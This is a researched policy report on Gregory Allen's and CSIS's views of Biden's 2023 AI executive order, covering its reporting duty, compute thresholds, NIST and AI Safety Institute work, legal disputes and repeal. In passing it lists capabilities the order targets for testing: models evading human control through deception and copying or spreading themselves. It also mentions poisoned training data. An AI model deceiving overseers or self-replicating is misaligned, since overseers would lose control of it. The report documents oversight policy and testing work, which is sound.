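# Gregory C. Allen and CSIS on Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI

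## The order, and what Allen and CSIS said about it

Executive Order 14110, on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, was the Biden administration's central act of AI policy. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government and directed federal agencies to produce a long list of guidelines, studies and plans. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

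Throughout that time Gregory C. Allen ran the AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. He and his colleagues broadly welcomed the order but doubted that it could do enough on its own. In *2024 AI Policy Forecast*, Allen and Adamson (2024) called it "a step toward U.S. AI regulation" and added that its efficacy would depend on Congress passing legislation and providing money. Three other CSIS scholars had reached much the same view the week the order was signed. Allen seems never to have written a paper on the order alone. His opinion of it appears in a report with a co-author and in interviews where he mostly asked the questions, so it matters who is speaking in each.

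### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It has the force of law, but the president can use only powers already granted by the Constitution or by statute. He cannot use an order to appropriate money, and the next president can cancel it. *Action on AI*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, described Biden's order as a direction to agencies to act within their existing resources and authorities.

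The wording of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows both limits. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to which Congress has given some independence from the president. Biden could encourage those regulators but not command them. The other limit was funding. The order told the Department of Energy to plan new tools for testing whether AI models could help someone create nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but the department had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed.

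A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the reporting duty, the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. Most of the rest of the order affected companies indirectly, through voluntary guidance or rules that agencies still had to write.

People who knew the order well disagreed on whether to call it regulation. Allen and Adamson wrote that in 2023 the US government "began to regulate" AI through administrative law, and they included the order in that. A year later, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Allen in a public interview, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), that the administration had taken "a light touch" and had set up standards rather than rules. The two descriptions fit different parts of the order, since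 companies above the reporting threshold had a legal duty to report, while the government's new testing guidance was only advice.

### Why the White House acted in October 2023

On 21 July 2023, according to Allen and Adamson's timeline, OpenAI, Meta, Google and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test products before release and to watermark AI-generated content. Nobody could enforce these commitments. Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI with new 'pressure tests'* (2023) reported that companies were then doing their own red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm) and had agreed to let third parties do some as well. It said that under the order the government would set standards for such tests, and developers of the riskiest systems would have to share their results with the government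 before release.

Congress was discussing AI legislation but had not passed it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had announced a framework for "comprehensive legislation" at CSIS on 21 June. On 13 September he opened a series of AI Insight Forums, where senators met with technology executives, researchers and civil society groups. More than 150 experts eventually took part. None of this was going to produce a law by the end of the year. In *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a CSIS commentary, James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank attributed the White House's reliance on executive power to that failure to legislate. They cited an earlier example, an August order restricting American investment in Chinese AI with possible military or intelligence uses.

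Biden went over the final text with his aides on the Thursday before the signing, in a meeting that Fortune (2023) reported ran 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers on the day he signed the order, and Buchanan told Allen that the code built heavily on the July commitments. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later, on 1 November, so American officials arrived with a signed order as well as the companies' July commitments. Vice President Kamala Harris attended, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI safety institute there.

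The order opens with a statement of purpose, eight principles and 33 definitions, which come before most of its instructions. The principles cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad, and the later sections follow the same sequence. The safety section contains the reporting duty, the tasks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department), and an instruction to prepare a separate memorandum on AI and national security. Elsewhere Biden asked for guidance on labeling AI-generated content, easier visas for foreign researchers, studies of AI's effects on workers, and a chief AI officer in each major agency. Deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with the earliest on safety and security. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked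 on the order at the White House and went on to direct the new AI Safety Institute, divided it into three parts in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview with Allen. They were measures to spur innovation, measures on the use of AI in fields such as lending and hiring where regulators already had authority, and work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The order did not set up a licensing system for advanced models, ban any category of use or require companies to publish their training data.

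### Gregory Allen

Allen came to the subject through defense. He holds a joint degree in public policy and business from Harvard and was head of market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin, according to a biography from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. In September 2019, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, announced that Allen, a former expert there, was joining the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Defense Department had created to speed up its use of AI (Stevens, 2019). As the center's director of strategy and policy, Allen oversaw the development and implementation of the department's AI strategy, worked on hiring and ethics, and met with foreign governments and militaries, including China's.

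CSIS (2022) announced Allen's arrival on 14 April 2022 as director of its AI Governance Project. By 2023 he headed the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (the "AI center" in this report). He still held that title on 14 January 2025, when he took part in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure*, a podcast about a different Biden order on AI. The series page for Allen's *The AI Policy Podcast* later listed him as a senior adviser. He announced his departure from CSIS on 16 April 2026 in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, where he handed the program to Aalok Mehta, the center's new director. CSIS's notice of that episode does not mention a new employer, and his current post is not publicly clear.

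This background helps to explain why he wrote so little about the order. His main subjects were military AI, semiconductor export controls and China. When he interviewed Buchanan, he ranked the October 2022 controls on chip sales to China as the administration's second most important foreign policy decision of that year, after its support for Ukraine. He urged the audience to read the 2024 national security memorandum and compared it to NSC-68, the 1950 paper that shaped American strategy in the Cold War. He gave the executive order no comparable praise and mostly discussed whether it would survive.

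### The record, and who speaks in it

Lewis, Benson and Frank, not Allen, wrote the CSIS commentary from the week of the signing. It is the easiest item to misattribute to Allen because it carries CSIS's name and a title close to the order's. Lewis, the lead author, was a senior vice president who directed the Strategic Technologies Program, and Benson ran a project on trade and technology. Only Frank, a senior fellow, belonged to Allen's center. Allen was also a senior fellow in Lewis's program, so the two were close colleagues, but that doesn't show that he agreed with every sentence. The three writers called the order "levelheaded" and thought it was as much a work plan as a rule.

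Allen's first substantial public statement on AI policy after the signing came on 6 December 2023, at the ninth of Schumer's forums. In his written testimony, Allen, in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators that what held back military AI was the Defense Department's own policies and processes more than the state of the technology. He asked Congress for four things:

- steady funding for computing infrastructure that the whole department, or at least a whole military service, could share, in place of a separate system for each weapon;
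- a few high-priority uses of AI, each with its own program and budget, with cheap autonomous systems as his leading example;
- looser rules on requirements and on what each pot of money may pay for, so that commanders in the field could test new systems and supply data;
- career paths that reward technical skill in AI, for soldiers and civilians alike.

Allen did not mention the executive order, then five weeks old, in his testimony. That omission means little, because the forum was about national security and Biden had deferred most of that subject to the later memorandum. The order also exempts AI components of national security systems from its red-teaming guidelines. In the testimony, Allen looked first to Congress and asked whether an agency with a mandate also had the money and people to carry it out. He took the same approach in what he co-wrote about the order a few weeks later.

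On 23 January 2024, Allen's center launched CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*, which he hosted with H. Andrew Schwartz. The first two episodes reviewed AI policy in 2023 and looked ahead to 2024. The *2024 AI Policy Forecast*, which appeared on 30 January, is the earliest known text under Allen's name that discusses the order.

The *2024 AI Policy Forecast* is the most important document here. Allen, the Wadhwani Center's director, was its first author, and Georgia Adamson, a research associate there, was its second. They wrote in the center's voice, under headings such as "The Wadhwani Center's Key Takeaways", and referred to Allen in the third person when reporting his appearance at the Senate forum. Its judgments can therefore fairly be attributed to Allen, though not to him alone. A grant from the Wadhwani Foundation paid for the work, according to the acknowledgment on the Forecast's CSIS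 page. The Forecast surveys a year of AI news, from chip exports to copyright suits, and discusses the order only in a few short passages: a timeline entry, a summary of American regulation, a discussion of how much governments were leaving to companies, and two of the ten questions the center planned to follow in 2024. Those two questions were how third-party red-teaming would work in practice and whether Congress could pass a comprehensive law.

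After the Forecast, the record is mostly spoken. Allen interviewed Kelly on 31 July 2024, just after the order's 270-day deadline, and nearly everything in the transcript about the order's contents comes from her. By her own account she was one of the driving forces behind the order, so she was well informed but hardly neutral. Allen's remarks are short, but some are plainly his own opinion. When Kelly said that safety promotes trust and so speeds up adoption, he replied that he "couldn't agree more" and compared AI to an electric car, which far fewer people would buy if it had a ten percent chance of bursting into flames. That puts him among those who thought the order's safety work would help the industry.

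The national security memorandum followed in October 2024. CNAS (2024) annotated the text, whose opening lines describe it as fulfilling subsection 4.8 of the order. Allen and Goldston wrote CSIS's guide to it, *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum is sometimes grouped with the order, but an opinion about one does not carry over to the other. One panelist at CSIS that December thought the two read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan answered that the same people had written both and that he found them consistent.

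Buchanan gave that answer on 9 December 2024, in an interview with Allen that CSIS also released as a podcast episode, *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan*. Allen speaks most freely about the order in this interview. Trump had won the election after promising in his platform to revoke it. Allen took the promise seriously but suggested, based on earlier panelists' comments, that the new team might keep some parts. He recalled that AI had been "a pretty bipartisan issue" in Trump's first term, when he was serving at the Pentagon, and that Trump's own AI orders had also dealt with safety and standards. He defended the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing by comparing it to government crash tests, which carmakers submit to because their customers want the results.

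Trump revoked the order six weeks later. On 27 January 2025, Allen's podcast discussed the repeal for roughly the first nine minutes of *Week 1 of the Trump administration, AGI timelines, and DeepSeek* (2025), then moved on to trade policy and Trump's own executive order on AI.

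## The reporting duty for the largest models

The order's strongest demand on private companies was in Section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to require reports from the developers of the largest AI models. In the Forecast, Allen and Adamson discussed this reporting duty as a case of government handing responsibility to AI companies, and they asked whether those companies could put safety ahead of profit. They also described the duty as stricter than it was, a common mistake at the time.

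### What companies had to report

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The White House text defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model must also be useful in many contexts and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The text gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if safeguards kept users from reaching them.

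Developers owed the government continuing reports on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them against theft;
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what they had done to improve those results.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they didn't train models.

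A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet. Biden therefore told Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, set technical conditions for reporting, and keep those conditions up to date. Until Commerce did so, who had to report depended on the amount of computation.

| Who reports | Interim threshold | Legal basis |
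|---|---|---|
| Developers of general models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Defense Production Act |
| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Defense Production Act |
| Holders of computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Defense Production Act |
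| US cloud providers with foreign customers | A model above 10^26 operations, trained on a cluster of the size above | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, so it could cover specialized models far smaller than a leading chatbot.

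The cloud provision was meant to show the government when foreigners rented American computers to train powerful models. Commerce was to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer training a model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass the same information to their US supplier, verify their customers' identities, and keep records of names, payment details and internet addresses. The legal basis was a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The interim rule covered only models that exceeded the training threshold and ran on a very large cluster, so a customer who used several smaller clusters would have escaped it. Cloud providers had no obligations under this provision until Commerce issued final rules.

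### How high the thresholds were

A cluster exactly at the order's reporting threshold could train a reportable model in about a month. Such a cluster has a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, at which it would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of that peak. At 40 percent of it, the same job takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

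The cluster limit is equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. A cluster that size was enormous in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, now puts the largest known AI data center at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. A training run using that many chips at 40 percent of their peak speed would pass the model threshold in about four days.

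No known model had reached 10^26 operations in training when Biden signed the order. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported Epoch's estimate that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had used about a fifth of that amount. Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, attended a White House briefing where an official explained that the threshold was meant to exclude existing models but probably cover the next generation. According to Epoch, training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would grow fivefold in about 14 months, or 2.3 doublings, and reach the threshold in May 2024, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

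Scharre nevertheless called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, which is what policymakers care about. He thought experts did not yet know how to define a dangerous model directly. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said companies might design models to perform just as well while staying under the threshold, particularly if they feared that reports would expose trade secrets.

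Later models support Scharre's point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the order's threshold of 10^26. OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new flagship later that year, and according to Epoch AI, the model's final training run used even less compute than GPT-4.5's. A developer could therefore release a better model with a smaller final run, and the 10^26 rule would not have covered it. This is weak evidence for Kaushik's prediction, though, because Trump had already revoked the order, and Epoch AI says market pressure discouraged OpenAI from taking the time to scale up further.

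The Forecast does not discuss the thresholds. Allen and Adamson were interested in what would happen once a model was covered.

### Who does the testing

Allen and Adamson wrote that the order left companies "to do the heavy lifting when it comes to due diligence." They saw a conflict of interest because AI companies were helping to regulate their own products while still developing them, and said this raised "serious questions" about whether the companies could put safety above profit. They quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, who imagined the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance was too complex for lawmakers and that banks should write their own rules against money laundering. She expected he would be laughed out of the room.

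Third-party red-teaming could ease that conflict, since the testers would not work for the company selling the model. Allen and Adamson did not assume that it would succeed, and they also asked whether the government could use the findings to keep up with models that were growing larger and more capable.

The Forecast, however, wrongly states twice that developers had to red-team their models and report the findings to the government before release. Paragraph 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order concerns only reporting. Companies had to report how a finished model performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on guidance that NIST had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy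 or spread itself. A company that had run no tests on those subjects would have had no results to submit. The paragraph sets no deadline tied to a model's release and does not require outside testers.

Many informed people read it much as Allen and Adamson did. The day after the signing, Axios reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* that some developers would have to submit all their results for government review before releasing a model. Raul and Mushka (2024), in *The U.S. Plans to ‘Lead the Way’ on Global AI Policy*, referred to "mandatory red-team testing". Their reading is defensible for the period after NIST finished its guidance, because a company can hardly report the results of a test it never ran. But the order never states outright that companies must test, and Henshall was more careful, writing that it explicitly required them only to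 report results.

The error hides how much the order left to companies, which could decide whether to test for a given danger, who would do the testing and when to release the model. The order's text therefore supports Allen and Adamson's worry about self-policing more strongly than their description of the order does.

Security experts interviewed by Axios doubted that red-teaming could be relied on so heavily, even if companies did it honestly. It works best when testers know what they are looking for, such as a specific type of software flaw. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at Data & Society, pointed out that nobody had settled what AI models should be allowed to reveal, which makes it hard to say when a model has failed. His colleague Brian Chen thought that enthusiasm for red-teaming was crowding out other checks, such as assessments of how an algorithm affects the people subject to it.

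### How far the Defense Production Act reached

The order did not say what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Henshall that this was "totally unclear". She saw the duty mainly as a way for the government to learn more, since a few companies were saying that they did not understand their own systems and that these might be dangerous. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a more active role for her department, saying on CNBC that it would judge whether companies' precautions were enough and hold them accountable.

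Any power to act on that judgment would have had to come from the Defense Production Act. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the government could use the law to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model, or even to have the model deleted. He argued that presidents had recently used it to force companies to produce things, and that it also allowed presidents to halt production. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, was more doubtful. He considered even the disclosure requirement "very aggressive" and thought an order against an unsafe model would be "a stretch" that might end up in court. He did not expect a lawsuit over the reports themselves, because nearly all the companies affected were already cooperating with the White House.

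Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2023), published reactions to the order on the day it was signed. Scharre called the duty to notify the government one of the order's most consequential steps and expected it to help ensure rigorous testing before release. His colleague Tim Fist was unsure whether existing law would let the government block an unsafe model, but he thought reporting would at least push companies in a safer direction.

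The fullest legal attack came shortly before the order's repeal, in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), published by the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra accepted that the act has a broad information clause, which lets the president require reports from "any person" as necessary to administer the act and gather information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. But Mehra argued that this power must serve the act's main purpose, securing the supply of goods needed for defense. AI was not in short supply, and the order also cited concerns such as discrimination and lost jobs. Mehra thought courts might want a clear connection between the reports and defense, and might doubt that Congress had meant to delegate so large a question without saying so. Mehra would have allowed a narrower order aimed at specific foreign threats.

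Part of this argument relies on language from outside section 4.2. The passages Mehra quotes about discrimination, workers and content labels come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, while section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure. Commerce also explained the connection to defense in detail when it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department argued that weapons makers, intelligence suppliers and cybersecurity firms would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, whether they were reliable and how well companies protected them. It added that officials had to prepare for hostile states or groups using the same models to make weapons.

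That is a reasonable case for collecting information. It gives much less support to Hammond's view that the government could order a model's deletion, because a power to study an industry does not include closing down its products. No court settled the matter, and Blanchard's guess that companies would not sue over the reports seems to have been right. Allen and Adamson did not address the legal basis in the Forecast.

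### From a survey to an unfinished rule

Commerce began collecting reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning dual-use foundation models. Raul and Mushka thought the duty was already binding and needed no further rule. Commerce kept the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful they were.

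The bureau later called this survey a pilot. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the proposed rule as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying defense industries. Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

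The proposal kept the general model threshold but changed the test for clusters, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data center. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models. The proposal also specified that the basic step in training, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, would count as two operations, a choice that could change a model's total by a factor of two.

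Few companies would have had to file. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology companies, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or some eight weeks of one employee's time. Mehra's concern that compliance might be costly enough to slow American AI is hard to reconcile with that figure, although a regulator may well underestimate the paperwork it requires.

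The timetable also allowed a company to release a model before reporting its test results. Suppose a company finished testing a model in late August and released it on 1 September. Its next quarterly notice would be due on 15 October, and its answers to any questions from the bureau would be due within 30 days of receiving them. Unless the bureau had asked for the results earlier, they could arrive six to ten weeks after the release. Officials would probably have known the model was coming, since the company had to report its training plans, but they might not have known how it did in its tests.

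The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule. Three months after comments closed, Trump revoked the order that had called for one. Commerce's power to survey industry came from the 1950 act, so in principle it could still have sent out questionnaires, but it was no longer instructed to make AI developers report continuously.

### Models above the line, and later laws

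According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have crossed the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the repeal. That was nine months later than the simple projection from GPT-4. Epoch AI had forecast that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. It estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold and 22 times GPT-4's total, which amounts to a doubling about every five months. The growth trend had held up, but no known model before Grok-3 had landed just above the threshold.

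No model released while the order was in force exceeded 10^26 operations, according to public estimates. Companies still had to report plans and computing clusters, and xAI was presumably training Grok-3 before Trump took office.

Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but marks the figure as speculative and gives a likely range that starts below the threshold. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that this run cost $490 million, so a run exactly at the threshold would cost around $100 million at the same price per operation.

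Most of these numbers are educated guesses, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch's estimates from models' test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error that large would put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models a compute rule covers, which is one of the better arguments for making companies report.

The number of covered models will also grow. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that under any law with a fixed threshold, regulators must either handle a great many models or raise the threshold. Biden's order allowed for this by telling Commerce to update its conditions regularly, but Commerce did not change the general threshold before the repeal.

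Later rules also used compute thresholds. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule used one to decide which models' weights needed protection, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish their safety plans, whereas Biden's order required developers to report to the government confidentially.

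The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than the one in Biden's order. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. Allen and Adamson had thought that Biden's order contained a similar duty. By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

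## The tasks given to Commerce and NIST

Apart from the reporting duty, the order mostly asked the Commerce Department for advice that companies did not have to follow. On the day of the signing, Commerce officials described their job in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* as a mix of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures". Most of the voluntary measures went to NIST, which has no power to regulate. Allen liked this arrangement. He argued that safer AI would find more buyers, which gives companies a reason to follow good advice, provided that buyers can tell which products are safe.

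### Deadlines and deliveries

Biden gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, for most of its safety work. NIST had to write companion guides on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) for two frameworks it had already published. The AI Risk Management Framework helps organizations find and manage risks in the AI they build or use, and the Secure Software Development Framework covers safe programming.

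Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration had to study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can sometimes remove. The department's Patent and Trademark Office had to explain how patent law applies to inventions involving AI.

| Task | Deadline | Position on 26 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework | 26 July 2024 | Final version out |
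| Secure software companion for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 | Final version out |
| Guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | 26 July 2024 | First public draft, on misuse |
| Testing environments for developers | 26 July 2024 | Free test software, called Dioptra |
| Start of work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities | 26 July 2024 | Under way at the AI Safety Institute |
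| Report on labeling and detecting AI-generated content | 26 June 2024 | Public draft since April |
| Guidance on the same tools | 180 days after that report | Expected later in the year |
| Report on open-weight models | 26 July 2024 | With the White House, not yet public |
| Plan for global work on AI standards | 26 July 2024 | Final version out |
| Guidance on which AI inventions qualify for patents | 26 July 2024 | Out |

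According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the generative AI companion lists 12 risks, such as easier cyberattacks and false statements presented as fact, and just over 200 suggested actions to manage them. The software companion deals partly with poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to make a model fail, for example by mistaking stop signs for speed limit signs. Dioptra lets developers and their customers test attacks on a model and measure how much the attacks worsen its performance.

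The AI Safety Institute first published its draft on misuse that day. The draft set out seven objectives and 21 practices meant to stop people from using a model to develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or make sexual images of children or nonconsenting adults. It also advised developers to publish more about their tests and give outsiders a way to report problems.

Kelly told Allen that the government had not missed any of the order's deadlines. That is true only if drafts count, because the order required NIST to "establish" guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days, and on day 270 NIST had only a draft, open for comment until 9 September. The lack of final guidelines mattered because the reporting requirement relied on them. Even so, NIST published three final documents in nine months, which is quick for a standards agency.

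### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

Accounts differ on who created the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The order assigned the safety tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, and did not mention an institute. The most similar name in the order is the AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security.

Commerce announced the institute later that week, during the Bletchley Park summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department was acting at Biden's direction, and the institute would support the duties the order gave Commerce. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Kelly as director, gave the same explanation. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather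 in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* instead dates the institute's formal founding to February 2024.

These accounts are compatible. Commerce created the institute alongside the order, at the president's request, to do work that the order had given to NIST, and took some months to set it up. Allen asked Kelly what the order had directed the institute to do, as if it had given the work to the institute rather than NIST, and she did not correct him. The difference became important in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. This canceled the instructions to Commerce but did not abolish the institute. But no statute protected the institute, so a new commerce secretary could change it at will.

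### What Allen told Kelly

According to the CSIS transcript of their July 2024 interview, Allen told Kelly that the order "doesn't do a ton" to regulate AI development and consisted mostly of voluntary guidelines to help industry. This description does not fit well with the Forecast, which had treated the order as regulation, but it is closer to the order's text.

Allen was interested in the institute because it was a safety agency but not a regulator. It could identify good practice, with help from companies and academics, but could not order anyone to follow it. He called NIST "a legendary agency for nerds everywhere" and pointed to its Nobel Prizes. He was also impressed that Kelly had recruited people such as Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. Allen noted that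 such researchers could earn far more in industry, and joked that the institute was not staffed by "government chumps". When companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models, he had wondered who in the government was qualified to check, but he now thought the government had such people.

Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests, that testing before release would begin that year, and that the government could contribute expertise on cyberattacks and biological threats from its defense, intelligence and health agencies. She also said that the institute would look at what models could do as well as how much computation had gone into them, since some smaller models were improving quickly. When Allen said that companies had requested independent government testing, she replied more modestly that such testing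 was part of the commitments they had made to the White House and the G7.

Some of Allen's questions were objections he raised for her to answer. He asked why the government needed its own experts if companies already had a reason to make safe products, and what she would say to people who thought safety meant slowing down. Neither question shows that he doubted the institute, and he agreed with her at once on the second. He did not ask what the institute would do if a company refused to cooperate.

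### How voluntary guidance could work

Allen used the example of an electric car that might catch fire to explain why a company would want its AI to be safe. He also described how NIST's guidance might reach a company that had no duty to read it. A bank's chief technology officer could ask Google or Microsoft to show that they were following the guidance, and the bank would then enforce it through its choice of supplier. Kelly added that the government could do the same as a buyer of AI.

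He emphasized common measurements even more. If the European Union required a safety score of ten and the United States accepted a five, he said, companies could manage the difference as long as both governments measured safety in the same way. Otherwise, American developers would need a separate compliance department for each market. This argument applies even if the United States has no strict rules of its own, since American companies sell in places that do. It also gave the institute an international role. In CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Allen and Adamson described the network of such institutes that Raimondo had launched in May 2024. The network's technical experts were to hold their first meeting in San Francisco that November.

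Advice can also become law later. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* predicted that the institute would turn the Risk Management Framework into concrete steps for testing models and reducing risks, which could support federal rulemaking "in every agency". The order itself gave Homeland Security 180 days to work the framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Regulators with no AI specialists could thus have used NIST's work.

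Companies took part in the institute's work. A year after Biden signed the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in the institute's consortium. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI was still asking policymakers in 2026 to give the institute's successor more money and support.

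The customer argument is weaker for dangers that mainly threaten people other than the customer. A car that catches fire hurts the person who bought it, but a model that helps someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers hurts people who were never customers. The institute's first draft guidance addressed harms of this second kind. Reputation and fear of lawsuits give companies some reason to prevent them, but a buyer looking for a cheap and capable model has less reason to pay for the precautions.

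Allen's other comparison, with government crash tests, has a similar gap, because NIST could offer AI companies tests but could not set binding standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Carmakers therefore answer to a regulator as well as to their customers.

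### Money, authority and secrecy

The institute was also small. In the interview, Allen said its British counterpart had a budget of £50 million a year, or about $65 million, and had already hired dozens of technical staff. He did not ask Kelly for her institute's figures. In November 2026, ABC News put the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives it about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated 49 times the American center's annual allocation.

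In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's duties now include testing foreign models and managing voluntary agreements with American developers. Its work changed less than the new name suggested. Transformer reported that CAISI was still testing and studying frontier models, and that Christiano still led its safety work.

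CAISI's standing fell further in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May, Commerce took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The administration has since renamed the center again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

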